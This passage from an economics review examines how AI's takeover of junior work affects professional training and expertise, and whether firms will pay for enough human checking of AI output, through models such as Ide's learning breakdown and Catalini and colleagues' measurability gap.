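The harm comes when the firm's earnings from a trainee no longer cover the cost of taking one on. Recruiting, setting someone up and correcting early mistakes cost money before the trainee produces anything. If these costs come to 150, the firm still gains from training at a ratio of 1.5, but at 1.2 it loses 28 and stops. Without setup costs it would train at any ratio above 1. Garicano likewise warned in his 2025 talk that the risk of collapse is greatest where onboarding is expensive. Two professions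 with the same ratio can therefore have very different prospects if their setup costs differ.

### When AI raises the ceiling

AI can also make a trained expert more productive. Suppose it raises H from 80 to 120 and the floor to 40. The floor is now well above the 29 at which trainees used to start, but the ratio of H to the floor is 3, so training again takes ten years. The firm earns 441, 50% more than before AI.

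In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (Martinez, 2026), Rayo describes the two effects as a race. He says of menial work that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." In a law firm, associates who start on more advanced work bill more from the start but finish their training sooner, so the partners collect those fees for fewer years. The partners may still gain overall if AI also lets well-trained associates do and bill much more work.

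A ratio above e is enough to protect a career, provided AI has not made experts less productive, but it is not necessary. With H at 120 and the floor at 60, the ratio is only 2, but the firm earns 416, compared with 294 before AI.

### Why training can fail without an externality

As in Becker's market, poaching does no damage in this model. A fully trained person can earn H anywhere, but the firm that trained them has already collected its payment. The firm and the trainee share the whole gain. In the model of Afrouzi and colleagues, by contrast, firms overlook automation's effect on how fast workers across an industry learn.

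Firms can still train too few people. In the career with a ratio of 1.2 and setup costs of 150, the firm would lose 28, so it doesn't train anyone. The trainee would get future earnings worth 667 today. Even someone who could earn 50 a year in another job, worth 500 today, would gain 167 from the training and would gladly cover the firm's loss. But the trainee has no money and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so the training doesn't happen even though it would have repaid its cost.

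A loan or grant of $28,000 would solve the problem in this case. So would a longer commitment, in which the graduate accepts pay of 70 instead of 80 for a little over four years. Martinez lists all three as possible remedies. The longer commitment needs a contract that courts will enforce, and the model assumes that no such contract exists. A private lender would have the same trouble enforcing a loan.

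Lending to every trainee would be less useful. The 2013 paper considers trainees who arrive with some cash and face a single firm. In the example, if a trainee had up to $294,000, the firm would take all of it and keep to its ten-year plan, so the trainee would learn no faster. Competition between firms can change this. In a simplified version of the model with many firms, trainees with more cash learn faster.

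Martinez favours better schooling, so that graduates arrive able to do more than AI does alone. Rayo recommends teaching general principles that apply to many kinds of work. In the bare model, schooling up to the floor makes no difference to the firm, which would have given away the same knowledge on the first day. Such schooling helps the firm only if providing that initial knowledge is costly, as it surely is in practice. If schools cut the setup cost from 150 to 100, the firm would again profit from training at a ratio of 1.2. Schooling far beyond the floor still benefits the student but leaves the firm with less knowledge to sell.

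The wage compression described in the previous section could also make the career worthwhile for the firm. Suppose a tenth of the graduate's output depends on knowledge of this firm, so the firm can keep paying 72 for 80 of output. If the ratio is 1.2 and the graduate never leaves, those later profits add 67 to the firm's earnings at the start. The total is then 188, which more than covers the setup costs of 150.

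### Measuring the ratio

Martinez explains that to find the ratio for a real career, a company would divide what a highly trained person produces with AI's help by what AI produces on its own. This follows an earlier abstract of Garicano and Rayo's 2025 paper. The later definition divides instead by the output of a novice just good enough to beat AI. The two definitions agree if a firm can sell AI's work without a person involved, but often it cannot.

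The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about training in radiology. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, notes that AI had beaten radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but that legal liability and the variation between real cases kept a person involved in every scan. If a hospital cannot use a reading that no doctor has approved, AI's standalone output is worth almost nothing to it, and the ratio by the earlier definition is enormous. That ratio would make training look safe, even though a beginner who is worse than AI at reading scans may still have nothing to offer the hospital. The later definition is therefore the better guide to whether trainees can cover their own cost.

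It is also hard to decide how much of the output to credit to the trainee. The equations above credit all of it once the trainee passes the floor. That is reasonable if the firm has more work than its AI can handle, since the AI can then do something else. But if there are only so many contracts to review and AI would otherwise review them for free, the trainee adds only the output above a. The firm would then earn (H − a)/(re), which at a ratio of 3 is 196 instead of 294. In that case, AI reduces the firm's earnings from training as soon as it can do any of the work, whatever the value of e. The balance between AI capacity and available work, which Garicano's essay treats as decisive for wages, matters just as much here.

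### A rising floor and slow learners

The calculations also assume that the floor stays fixed for up to ten years, but it rises as AI improves. At a ratio of 3, a trainee starts at 29 against a floor of 27 and gains about 10 per cent a year. If the floor doubles every three years, it passes the trainee within the first year and a fully trained expert before the end of the fifth. A trainee who expected this would not give up ten years' pay for the training. If AI raises the output of experts as fast as it raises the floor, the ratio stays the same, so a firm has to forecast both the floor and expert output.

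Firms also cannot pass on knowledge faster than novices can learn it, a limit that Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo (2021) study in apprenticeships. This limit matters most where AI has shortened the time a trainee will work unpaid. At a ratio of 1.2, that time is at most 1.8 years. If learning to catch a subtle flaw in a contract takes five years, the firm will have to pay the trainee for most of that time and will earn less than the table shows. The model also leaves out the practice that juniors lose when AI does their work.

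The 2013 model also assumes that no other firm hires a half-trained trainee and finishes the teaching. If rivals did, they would benefit from the knowledge the first firm gave away at the start, and poaching would again discourage training.

Finally, the model takes the value of an expert's output as given, although a shortage of experts would raise that value and therefore the ratio. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* that working out how many trained people the economy produces requires a model with many firms hiring in the same labour market.

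## Models of the whole economy when AI does the junior work

If many firms cut back on training juniors at the same time, the number of experts changes, and so does the pay of experts and juniors. Several recent models include these effects across a whole economy. In all of these models, AI can reduce how much juniors work or learn, but the market then trains too few people only in some.

### Novices who cannot pay to learn

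In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) divides a working life into twenty years as a novice and twenty as an expert. Each expert needs some routine tasks done and can give them to novices or to machines. For each task, a novice works with one randomly chosen expert. Novices later become as skilled as the best expert they worked with, unless they have a better idea of their own.

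Novices will work for less because they are learning, but they have no savings, so their wage cannot fall below zero. (A floor at a living wage would have the same effect.) Suppose a machine can do a task for $10. A novice would do it for nothing but would need $12 worth of supervision, and would learn something worth $5 in later earnings. Giving the task to the novice is worthwhile because it costs $2 more and adds $5. The novice would gladly pay the $2 but does not have it, so the expert uses the machine, and the result is too much automation.

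Giving novices money would solve only part of the problem. Novices cannot tell the best experts from the others before working with them, so a very good expert has to pay them as much as any other expert does. A novice who learns more will therefore be a better teacher later but will earn nothing extra for teaching. Novices ignore this benefit to the next generation, an externality, when they decide how much to learn. Ide finds that either the lack of money or the externality is enough to cause too much automation.

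### Three long-run outcomes

Ide's equation for how skill passes from one generation of experts to the next is

k₍t+1₎ = (L + ν)^θ × k₍t₎

where k is the skill level of a generation, L is the number of experts each novice learns from, and ν is the contribution of novices' own ideas. The exponent θ is higher when experts differ more in skill, which makes it more useful to meet another one. Leaving aside novices' own ideas, a generation that learns from one expert each will be as skilled as the last. If novices meet more than one expert, they can learn from the best of them, and skills rise. If they meet fewer than one on average, skills fall.

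The price of machines determines how many experts each novice meets. When novices' wage is zero, an expert hands them tasks until supervising one more would cost as much as a machine. In Ide's numerical illustration, each expert needs three tasks done, and the cost of supervising one more task equals the number already handed over. If a machine costs 1.2 per task, experts hand over 1.2 tasks. With θ at 0.5, skills grow by a factor of the square root of 1.2, or about 10 per cent a generation. If the price falls to 1.05, they grow by only 2.5 per cent.

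Ide calls this outcome **Constrained Learning**. Skills keep growing, but novices would pay to take over more of the machines' tasks if they could. If machines cost 3 or more, novices do all the routine work and skills grow as fast as possible, which he calls **Full Learning**.

At a machine price of 0.75, experts hand over too few tasks to novices to maintain the next generation's skills. Each new generation of experts then has less to teach novices, so novices ask for higher wages, and experts replace more of them with machines. Skills and output fall towards a minimum in what Ide calls a **Learning Breakdown**. This can also happen at a higher machine price if the first generation of experts has too little to teach.

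Cheaper machines benefit the experts who are working when the price falls. If skills were already growing, later generations end up worse off than they would have been without the price cut. Technology that makes novices easier to supervise, for example by catching their mistakes, gives experts a reason to hire more of them and raises long-run growth.

### How much growth might be lost

Suppose AI takes over a fraction a of the tasks that novices do. Each novice then learns from (1 − a)L experts instead of L. If people spend T years as novices and T as experts, yearly growth was (L + ν)^(θ/T) − 1 and is now ((1 − a)L + ν)^(θ/T) − 1. The difference in percentage points is

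Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

where g is the growth rate before automation and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on existing knowledge, as opposed to having new ideas.

Ide sets g at 2 per cent, the American average over the past 150 years, T at 20 years, θ at 0.5 and x at 65 per cent, so x^(1/θ) is 0.65 squared, or 0.4225. If AI automates 30 per cent of entry-level tasks, the inner bracket is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4225, or 0.873. Raising that to the power of 0.025 gives about 0.9966. Subtracting the result from 1 and multiplying by 102 gives a loss of about 0.35 percentage points of growth a year. If AI automates 5 per cent of the tasks, the loss is about 0.05 points.

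These losses accumulate. Ide combines the larger one with other economists' forecast that AI will raise productivity by 7 per cent in total. In his calculation, the automation takes place in 2035, the gain is gone by 2055, and output in 2100 is 14 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. If firms create new junior jobs after twenty years, growth recovers fully and output ends up almost exactly where it would have been without AI.

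The size of the loss depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. To get x, Ide took estimates of how much growth comes from knowledge crossing borders and doubled them, assuming that knowledge spreading within a country matters as much. Across the values he tries for x and θ, the yearly loss from automating 30 per cent of tasks ranges from 0.04 to 0.54 points. He presents the calculation as an illustration, not a forecast. It omits new ideas that AI contributes, which could raise growth by more than the loss. It also treats all entry-level tasks as equally instructive, so the loss would be much smaller if AI mainly took over tasks that taught people little.

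The 0.35 points is the difference between growth with and without the automation, so it isn't an estimate of underinvestment either. The formula gives the same answer whether or not the automation was worthwhile. Measuring the harm from the market's failure would require comparing the amount of automation that firms choose with the best amount.

### AI assistants for experts

In the model so far, machines do only routine tasks. Ide then adds an AI assistant that experts can consult. Experts who know less than the assistant can produce as much as if they had its skill, minus the cost of using it, while better experts gain nothing. In a Learning Breakdown, output then falls only to the assistant's level rather than to the minimum, because the assistant makes up for some of what people failed to learn as novices.

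But novices who expect to have an assistant later have less reason to learn now, so they ask for higher wages, and experts use machines instead. This can cause a breakdown in an economy that has only modest expertise but whose skills would otherwise have kept growing.

This happens because Ide assumes that the assistant's reasoning is opaque. A novice who watches an expert use it learns only to ask the assistant. If experts could understand its reasoning and pass it on, novices would learn it at work and would still want to learn. He therefore recommends that governments encourage AI systems that can explain their reasoning. He also notes that AI companies have a reason not to build such systems, since customers who learned from them would need them less.

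The outcome also depends on how long assistants keep improving. If they improve faster than people would have by learning from one another, the economy grows faster with them. The danger is that they improve quickly, people stop learning, and progress then slows.

The model probably exaggerates how well an assistant can make up for an overseer's lost skill. In the model, weak experts get the full benefit of the assistant's skill just by consulting it. But an overseer also has to notice when the assistant is wrong, which is hardest for someone who knows less than it does.

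### Learning that no firm can provide alone

A novice in Ide's model could at least buy more learning by accepting lower pay, until the wage reached its floor. In the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, not even a rich novice can do this. Workers' skills grow at the rate

φ = δ × (f − τ*)

where f is the number of tasks in an occupation, τ* is the number that firms have automated, and δ measures how much people learn from the rest. AI affects both numbers. Suppose an occupation has 100 tasks, of which AI does 40, leaving 60 for workers to learn from. If cheaper AI takes over 20 more tasks but also helps managers create 30 new ones for people to do, workers have 70 tasks and learn faster than before.

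Each firm is too small to affect how fast people in the occupation learn, and its workers can take their skills elsewhere, so it ignores the effect on learning when it automates or creates a task. A worker could offer to take a pay cut in return for more learning, but the firm employs many workers, and one pay cut is too small to change its decision. All the workers would gain if enough of them took a cut, but each would prefer that the others did so. Lending money to trainees would not solve this.

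This assumption fits some kinds of learning better than others. A law firm partner can give an associate more contracts to draft, and the associate could in principle accept lower pay in return. A single associate would find it harder to pay for the variety of work that comes from a whole profession still doing many things by hand.

If people can learn enough on the job, the same price of AI can lead to either of two self-sustaining outcomes, or equilibria. In the better one, workers learn quickly and so wait longer before becoming managers. Skilled labour is plentiful, which keeps wages per unit of skill low and makes automation less attractive. The workers who eventually become managers are highly skilled and create many new tasks, which keep the next generation learning.

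In the worse equilibrium, people learn little as workers and move into management early. The remaining workers are scarce and expensive, so firms automate more. The new managers have little skill and create few tasks, so the next generation learns little too. High pay for junior workers can therefore be a sign that few people are learning.

Cheaper AI speeds up learning in the better equilibrium and slows it in the worse one. If the price falls low enough, learning in the worse equilibrium can stop, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap. In their numerical example, firms' profits are nearly the same in both equilibria, so workers bear almost all of the loss from being in the worse one. Where people have less capacity to learn on the job, there may be only one equilibrium and no trap. Afrouzi and colleagues don't measure how close real economies are to having two equilibria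 and leave that to later work.

Their remedy is a tax on profits from automated tasks and a subsidy for spending on the creation of new ones. Both have the same rate:

1 − (1 − κ)^(η−1)

Here κ is the value to society of the learning that comes from keeping a task with workers, as a share of their wages, and η measures how strongly demand for a task's output responds to its price. If κ were 5 per cent, it would be best to automate a task only if AI could do it for less than 95 per cent of what the workers cost. With η at 4, the value in the paper's numerical example, the tax and the subsidy would each be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

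A tax on all AI could do harm, because managers also use AI to create new tasks. A wage subsidy would improve both decisions but would also lead firms to produce too much in each task they left to workers. The paired tax and subsidy avoid these problems, though a government would have to distinguish spending on new tasks from other spending on managers and AI. The paired policies may also fail to get an economy out of the trap. Afrouzi and colleagues show that the best outcome is an equilibrium under these policies, but not that it is the only one.

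### Hiring freezes and lost cohorts

A fall in junior hiring could also be temporary. Friebel and colleagues model firms with a fixed amount of work to share between juniors and more productive seniors. Each period some people leave, and some juniors become skilled enough to be seniors. In the long run, the number of juniors per senior is

S = d_h / [q × (1 − d_l)]

where d_h and d_l are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave, and q is the share of juniors who acquire a senior's skills.

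Suppose that each year 10 per cent of seniors and 20 per cent of juniors leave, and 10 per cent of juniors learn enough to become seniors. A firm with 100 seniors has to replace 10 a year. Every 100 juniors supply 8 new seniors a year, because 10 qualify but 2 of them leave, so the firm needs 125 juniors.

If AI makes people more productive, the firm needs fewer juniors and seniors, but the long-run ratio between them stays the same because it does not depend on productivity. In the model, only faster learning changes that ratio permanently. If AI doubles the speed at which juniors qualify, the firm needs only about 63 juniors per 100 seniors, and it changes from a pyramid, with more juniors than seniors, to what consultants call a diamond.

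A rise in productivity can cause a severe but temporary hiring freeze. With the values Friebel and colleagues use in one simulation, a firm starts with 41 seniors and 43 juniors, and AI then makes each senior 73 per cent more productive and each junior 2 per cent more. The existing seniors can now do almost all the work, so the firm keeps only one junior. Two-fifths of the seniors leave in each period, so a period represents several years. By the next period almost nobody has replaced those who left, and the firm has 24 seniors and needs 40 juniors. In the period after that it has 30 seniors and 26 juniors, and it eventually settles at 29 seniors and 30 juniors.

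People who start their careers during the freeze are a "lost cohort", with few jobs in which to learn. The next cohort benefits from the resulting shortage of seniors. A hiring boom can also come before the freeze. If lower costs attract many new customers and new firms enter the market, they need staff at once. There are no extra seniors to hire, so they take on juniors. Those juniors later become a surplus of seniors, and hiring then falls.

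Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, called replacing junior staff with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because ten years later nobody would have learned anything. The firms in this model look ahead and still freeze hiring. Even when skills are partly firm-specific, so that a firm values the seniors it trained itself, it does not hire extra juniors to prepare for a shortage, because they would cost more than they would later be worth to the firm. A freeze therefore does not prove that managers are short-sighted. Friebel and colleagues do not compare the freeze with what would be best for society, so their results address how many people firms train and when experts are scarce, but not whether the market trains too few.

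A shortage of seniors may not show up in pay either. When juniors and seniors can easily do each other's work, as in the basic model, wages change as soon as AI arrives and then stay constant through the freeze and the rebound. If their work is complementary, seniors earn more relative to juniors while seniors are scarce.

Friebel and colleagues also look at American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025, including about 618,000 from 55 technology firms and 1.16 million from 605 finance firms. After 2022, more firms in both industries advertised no junior jobs, and the ratio of junior to senior advertisements fell. A lasting fall in that ratio would point to faster learning, but the fall so far could also be the start of a temporary freeze. Friebel and colleagues treat the pattern as descriptive, and advertisements show whom firms want to hire rather than whom they employ.

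### When lower output is efficient

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior work can reduce an economy's output even without a market failure. Workers in the model can borrow freely, and competition makes their pay equal to what they produce. They choose between a career in which junior work leads to a better-paid senior job and one in which experience makes no difference.

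Suppose the career with a ladder pays 40 in the first half of a working life and 90 in the second, while the other pays 60 in each half. If people value money in the second half two-thirds as much as money in the first, both careers are worth 100 to them. The career with a ladder produces more output over a lifetime, 130 compared with 120, but more of it comes late.

Now AI does junior work slightly more cheaply than people. Junior pay falls to 34 and senior pay rises to 96. The total is still 130, but the career is now worth only 98 to someone starting out, so a person who was undecided chooses the other career, and their lifetime output falls from 130 to 120. Junior pay falls by as much as senior pay rises only when AI saves firms very little, which is also when output falls. If the savings are large enough, the direct productivity gain exceeds this loss and output rises.

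The outcome is efficient in the economist's sense that no policy could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. People who are already seniors when AI arrives get the higher senior pay without having accepted the lower junior pay, and preventing the fall in output would take that gain away from at least some of them. Later generations who start as juniors and become seniors are worse off, so a government might still choose to help them at others' expense. But the lost training is not underinvestment, because the person in the example would have given up 100 to get something worth 98.

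Asriyan and colleagues apply the model to industrial robots in the United States, treating people outside the labour force as those in the career without a ladder. They estimate that robots could do 21 per cent of junior tasks and 6 per cent of senior ones. At cost savings of 30 per cent, a figure from earlier research, robots raise output in the model by about 2.6 per cent. The rise would have been 3.5 per cent if people had not moved out of careers with a ladder, so this movement reduces the gain by about a quarter but does not turn it into a loss. Most of the gain is in work done at home, and market output rises by only about half a per cent.

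They test the theory with American census data from 1970 to 2020, comparing industries where robots mainly threatened younger workers' jobs with others equally exposed to robots overall. Industries where the threat was one standard deviation more concentrated on younger workers lost about 10 per cent more of their employment after 1980. Their workers also became older on average and, in separate survey data, had pay that rose more steeply over their careers. The employment result holds with a different measure of exposure to robots and with 1990 as the starting year.

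These findings fit the theory, but they do not show that the market was efficient. An industry's workforce would also shrink and age if its firms had stopped hiring juniors who could not pay for their training. Data on pay by age cannot easily separate the two explanations either. It would help to know whether young people turned down junior jobs because of the pay or looked for them and found none. The evidence also comes mostly from physical work, and junior lawyers or programmers may learn differently.

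### Expertise as a shared resource

In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) compares a profession's experts to a common pasture that farmers overgraze. A firm that replaces a junior with AI keeps all the savings, while every firm that hires from the profession shares the loss of future experts. Existing experts keep catching AI's errors, so the problem stays hidden for years.

Becker's reply to the poaching argument also applies to the comparison with a shared pasture, because a firm pays a salary to the expert it hires, while a farmer pays nothing for extra grass. The comparison works better if experts earn less than they are worth to the firms that hire them. It also works for benefits that nobody pays experts for, such as Lovett's example of a profession's ability to supply regulators and help in a crisis.

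Lovett predicts that expertise will be depleted, mainly in professions where people learn through junior desk work, but does not claim that this has already happened. Nursing and the building trades are less vulnerable. The proposed remedies draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that successfully managed shared resources. They include monitoring, penalties that increase with repeated violations, and rules that members help to make. Professions with licensing bodies already have institutions that could do some of this, but software has few such institutions.

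Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) formally model a similar concern in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. As Afrouzi and colleagues describe the model, general knowledge is a public good, and an economy can end up in a state where people no longer add to it by learning. Cai (2026) notes in *The AI Skill Trap* that AI replaces people's own effort to learn in this model. According to Afrouzi and colleagues, the proposed remedy concerns how accurate AI's information should be, rather than a tax on its use.

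In Cai's model, relying on AI also makes AI itself harder to improve. AI systems learn from records of what workers do, and when a worker lets AI do the work, those records mostly repeat what the AI has already learned. Workers ignore this effect and use AI too much. Some also lose so much skill that rebuilding it is no longer worthwhile for them, and they depend on AI for the rest of their careers.

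If all newcomers start with very little skill, as recent graduates might, the best policy in Cai's calibrated model cuts the average share of work that people give to AI from 88 to 39 per cent. The policy raises lifetime welfare by 11.8 per cent in the long run, but by only 0.3 per cent after counting the output lost while people relearn their skills. Even under this policy, a group of low-skilled workers remains dependent on AI, because the losses from retraining them would outweigh the benefits. Cai's argument applies mainly to work such as legal analysis, where it can take a long time to find out whether a judgement was right. It applies less where a computer can check the answer, because AI can then improve without new examples from people.

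### Failures and remedies compared

Lending to trainees would solve part of the problem in Ide's model but none of it in the model of Afrouzi and colleagues. Asriyan and colleagues assume that trainees can already borrow. If junior hiring fell, a government would therefore need to know why before choosing a policy.

| Model | Source of failure | Is the outcome efficient? | Remedy implied |
|---|---|---|---|
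| Ide | Novices cannot pay to learn, and better experts earn nothing extra for teaching | No | Subsidise mentoring and training, or tax entry-level automation |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | No firm or worker takes account of how fast the occupation learns | No | Tax automation profits and subsidise new tasks at the same rate |
| Friebel and colleagues | None identified | Not assessed | Firms that need a stable supply of seniors can smooth junior hiring |
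| Asriyan and colleagues | None | Yes | No policy can prevent the loss without hurting someone |
| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | General knowledge is a public good | No | Adjust how accurate AI's information is |
| Lovett | Firms use a shared pool of experts without replacing them | No, if the prediction is right | Shared rules and monitoring within professions |
| Cai | Workers ignore the harm their AI use does to shared data | No | Reduce AI use, mainly among people with middling skills |

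## Whether firms will want enough oversight

Even if trainees could borrow freely and firms fully accounted for how fast a profession learns, firms would train only as many overseers as they wanted to employ. That could be too few, because a firm that releases unchecked AI work does not always bear the harm when the work is wrong.

Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts, and 1 per cent of them contain an error that will cost somebody $20,000. The average harm is $200 a contract, and a lawyer who would catch every error costs $100 a contract, so checking is worth the money. But if the firm expects to bear only 30 per cent of the harm, checking saves it $60 a contract, so it sends the contracts out unchecked and other people lose an average of $140 on each. This firm has no reason to train an overseer, however little the training costs. If it expected to bear 60 per cent of the harm,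 checking would save it $120 a contract and it would hire the lawyer.

If clients knew which contracts a lawyer had read, they would pay less for the others, and the firm would bear the harm through lower fees. The problem is therefore worst where clients cannot tell which contracts were read, or where the harm falls on someone who is not a client.

### The cost of doing work and the cost of checking it

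*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this problem across a whole economy. For each task, it compares the cost of having AI do the work to the cost of having a person check it.

In the simpler version of the model, they rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost of automating task i is i/K, where K stands for computing power, so every task gets cheaper to automate as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

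c(i) = w × t(i) / S

where w is an expert's wage, t(i) is the time before a mistake comes to light, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to find out that an investment was a bad one. Reading the proposal might take an afternoon, but Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because the person who approved the work is responsible for it throughout. Experience lowers the cost by helping an expert foresee the outcome.

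Firms use AI for a task if it costs less than the human wage, and they have a person check the result if checking costs less than a verification budget, B. Suppose the wage, w, is 100, B is 40 and S is 4. A task with a delay of 1 then costs 25 to check, and one with a delay of 3 costs 75. If AI can do both for less than the wage, firms check the first and release the second unchecked.

The **measurability gap** is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI can do 70 per cent of tasks and people can afford to check 50 per cent, the gap is 20 points. This can understate the danger, because AI may be unable to do some of the checkable tasks. If it cannot do 10 of those 50 points, people can check only 40 of the 70 points that AI does, and the other 30 go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues treat this unchecked work as the real source of risk.

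They argue that the gap will widen because computing power can grow much faster than human experience. This conclusion depends partly on their defining human verification as the checking that machines cannot yet do. Once a machine can run a check, as it runs a software test, they count that check as execution.

A firm in the model chooses its verification budget to minimise

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

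C(B) is the firm's spending on checks, L is the amount of AI work it uses, s is the share of that work it can verify with budget B, and τ measures how closely the AI does what people intended. The term ℓ is the price the firm pays for harm from unverified work, through lawsuits, insurance premiums or lost reputation. If ℓ is close to zero, the firm spends as little as it can on checking, even when the harm to others is large. Its checking also produces precedents and tools that other firms can use, but the firm has no reason to count that benefit when it sets its budget.

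Under the same expression, less checking can be the right choice. As τ rises, unchecked work does less harm, so the best budget falls.

### How expertise runs down

Catalini and colleagues use the name **Missing Junior Loop** for the loss of expertise when AI takes over the work that taught it. In the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work (T) and on simulated practice (P), and a fraction d of it fades each year. It settles at

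S = (T + P) / d

If people spend 40 per cent of their time on routine work and none on simulated practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year, S is 4, as in the example. If AI does half of the routine work, S falls towards 2. The task that cost 25 to check will eventually cost 50, which is more than the budget of 40, so firms will stop checking it.

The fall is slow. With these numbers, the cost of a check takes almost 14 years to reach 40, so a firm could cut junior work today and notice nothing for a decade. Spending 20 per cent of people's time on simulated practice would keep S at 4, if an hour of practice taught as much as an hour of work. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make such practice much better, but they add that AI can also learn to do any task that people can simulate perfectly. Simulators may therefore be least useful for teaching the judgement that firms most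 need from people.

In an extension of the model, pay rises faster than experience. If the wage is proportional to experience to the power 1.5, doubling an expert's experience multiplies the wage by 2.8 and raises the cost of a check by 41 per cent. Firms would then reserve their best people for work with heavy liability, such as health care or defence, and check only samples of the rest. But the extension weakens the argument about juniors, because less experienced reviewers are now cheaper. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate which version is more accurate, and most of the model's other quantities are also assumptions.

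Experts may also erode their own advantage. When a senior lawyer corrects an AI draft, the correction becomes an example that can be used to train the next AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the **Codifier's Curse**. Experts might gain as a group by withholding their corrections, but any expert who refuses the work loses the fee to one who accepts it. The prospect of a shorter career makes it less worthwhile to spend years training as an overseer. The effect is weaker where a correction records the change but little of the expert's reasoning.

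### When AI checks AI

A firm can cut the cost of checking by using a second AI. In the model, the second AI becomes cheaper than an expert once there is enough computing power, and the share of work that seems to be verified rises.

Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI system and the AI that checks it may share blind spots. Suppose the first system makes an error in 10 of every 1,000 contracts, and the checker catches 90 per cent of errors on a general test. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, 1 bad contract gets through. If both learned from the same texts, the checker may be misled by the same things and catch only 20 per cent of the first system's errors. Then 8 bad contracts get through, although a firm relying on the general test would expect 1.

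When one AI system checks another, the risk of missed errors depends on how similar the two systems' errors are. Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for shared errors without measuring it, and their argument is strongest when both systems have the same architecture. A checker from a different developer, or one with access to different information, would share fewer errors with the system it checks.

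Some machine checks do not have this problem. A proof assistant such as Lean applies fixed rules to every step of a formal proof, so the errors of the AI that wrote the proof do not carry over to the check. People can know that the proof is valid without following the argument, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Catalini and colleagues also include mathematical proofs and protein structures among the things that people can verify without understanding how AI produced them.

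In software, tests can catch many faults without a person, but Catalini and colleagues give the example of code that passes every test and still contains a vulnerability deep in one of the components it relies on. With better tests, a firm may need fewer programmers to read code, but those who can decide what to test may become more valuable.

### Paying people to stay alert

Now suppose the law firm bears all the harm from its contracts and wants a lawyer to check them. It can see that she approves each one but not how closely she reads. Reading carefully takes time and effort that she values at $100. The firm pays her only for contracts that turn out to be correct.

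Suppose reading a contract carefully costs the reviewer $100 of effort. If 10 per cent of the AI's drafts contain an error, careful reading raises her chance of payment by 10 percentage points, so she needs $1,000 a contract to make the effort worthwhile. The firm will pay this, because her work saves it an average of $2,000. If AI improves and only 1 per cent of drafts contain an error, she needs $10,000 a contract, but her work saves the firm an average of only $200. The firm therefore stops asking for careful reading, even though $100 of effort would prevent $200 of harm. Firms can thus want too little checking even when they are fully liable.

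In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this difficulty the **human-AI contracting paradox**. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, firms may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, accepting occasional failures, or choosing less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already found that an organisation might invest less in AI's reliability so that its staff keep making an effort.

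Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. If AI is wrong with probability p and a reviewer who makes effort e corrects its errors with probability q(e), the final work is correct with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

A reviewer's effort matters only when the AI is wrong, which happens in a fraction p of cases. If the reviewer earns a fixed payment for each correct answer, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Random spot checks do not avoid this, because they still reward accuracy that comes mostly from the AI. Under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as p approaches zero. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, however, the lower bound that Yin and colleagues prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If errors fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 per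 cent, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples, so a better-designed contract might cost much less than a simple one.

The result also assumes that payments cannot be negative. If the firm could fine the lawyer $10,000 for each error she missed, she would read carefully for ordinary pay. Few people could pay such fines, but the threat of losing a licence or a reputation has a similar effect. The paradox therefore probably fits anonymous data labellers better than partners in a law firm.

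Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The law firm could insert a known error into 5 per cent of its contracts and pay the lawyer $2,000 for each one she catches. Careful reading would then earn her an average of $100 a contract, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to spot the difference, and somebody has to remove those she misses before the contracts go out. AI errors that people have already corrected are a good source, if the firm has kept enough of them.

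Planted errors might also help reviewers keep their skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a related result, which it credits to Singh and colleagues, about the share of cases that people must work on themselves to avoid losing their ability to do the job without AI. The share is

h = γ / (φ × π + γ)

where π is the rate at which AI fails, φ is how much people learn from a failure, and γ is how fast their skill fades when they do not practise. If φ is 1 and γ is 0.05, people must work on 20 per cent of cases when AI fails a fifth of the time, and on 83 per cent when it fails 1 per cent of the time. Planting errors in a further 5 per cent of cases would bring the second figure down to about 45 per cent, if planted errors teach as much as real ones. The formula assumes that people learn nothing from checking correct work. Letting them learn something from it makes the effect smaller,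 but the effect disappears only if correct work teaches as much as a failure.

### Liability and legal duties

Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent harm to other people, and it is the remedy Catalini and colleagues emphasise most. They predict that AI companies will compete to sell work with a guarantee, and that the best experts will gather in a few firms with enough capital to cover the losses. Such firms would have a strong interest in good overseers. But if there were only a few of them, they could also poach overseers from one another, and Stevens found that training suffers most in this kind of partly competitive market.

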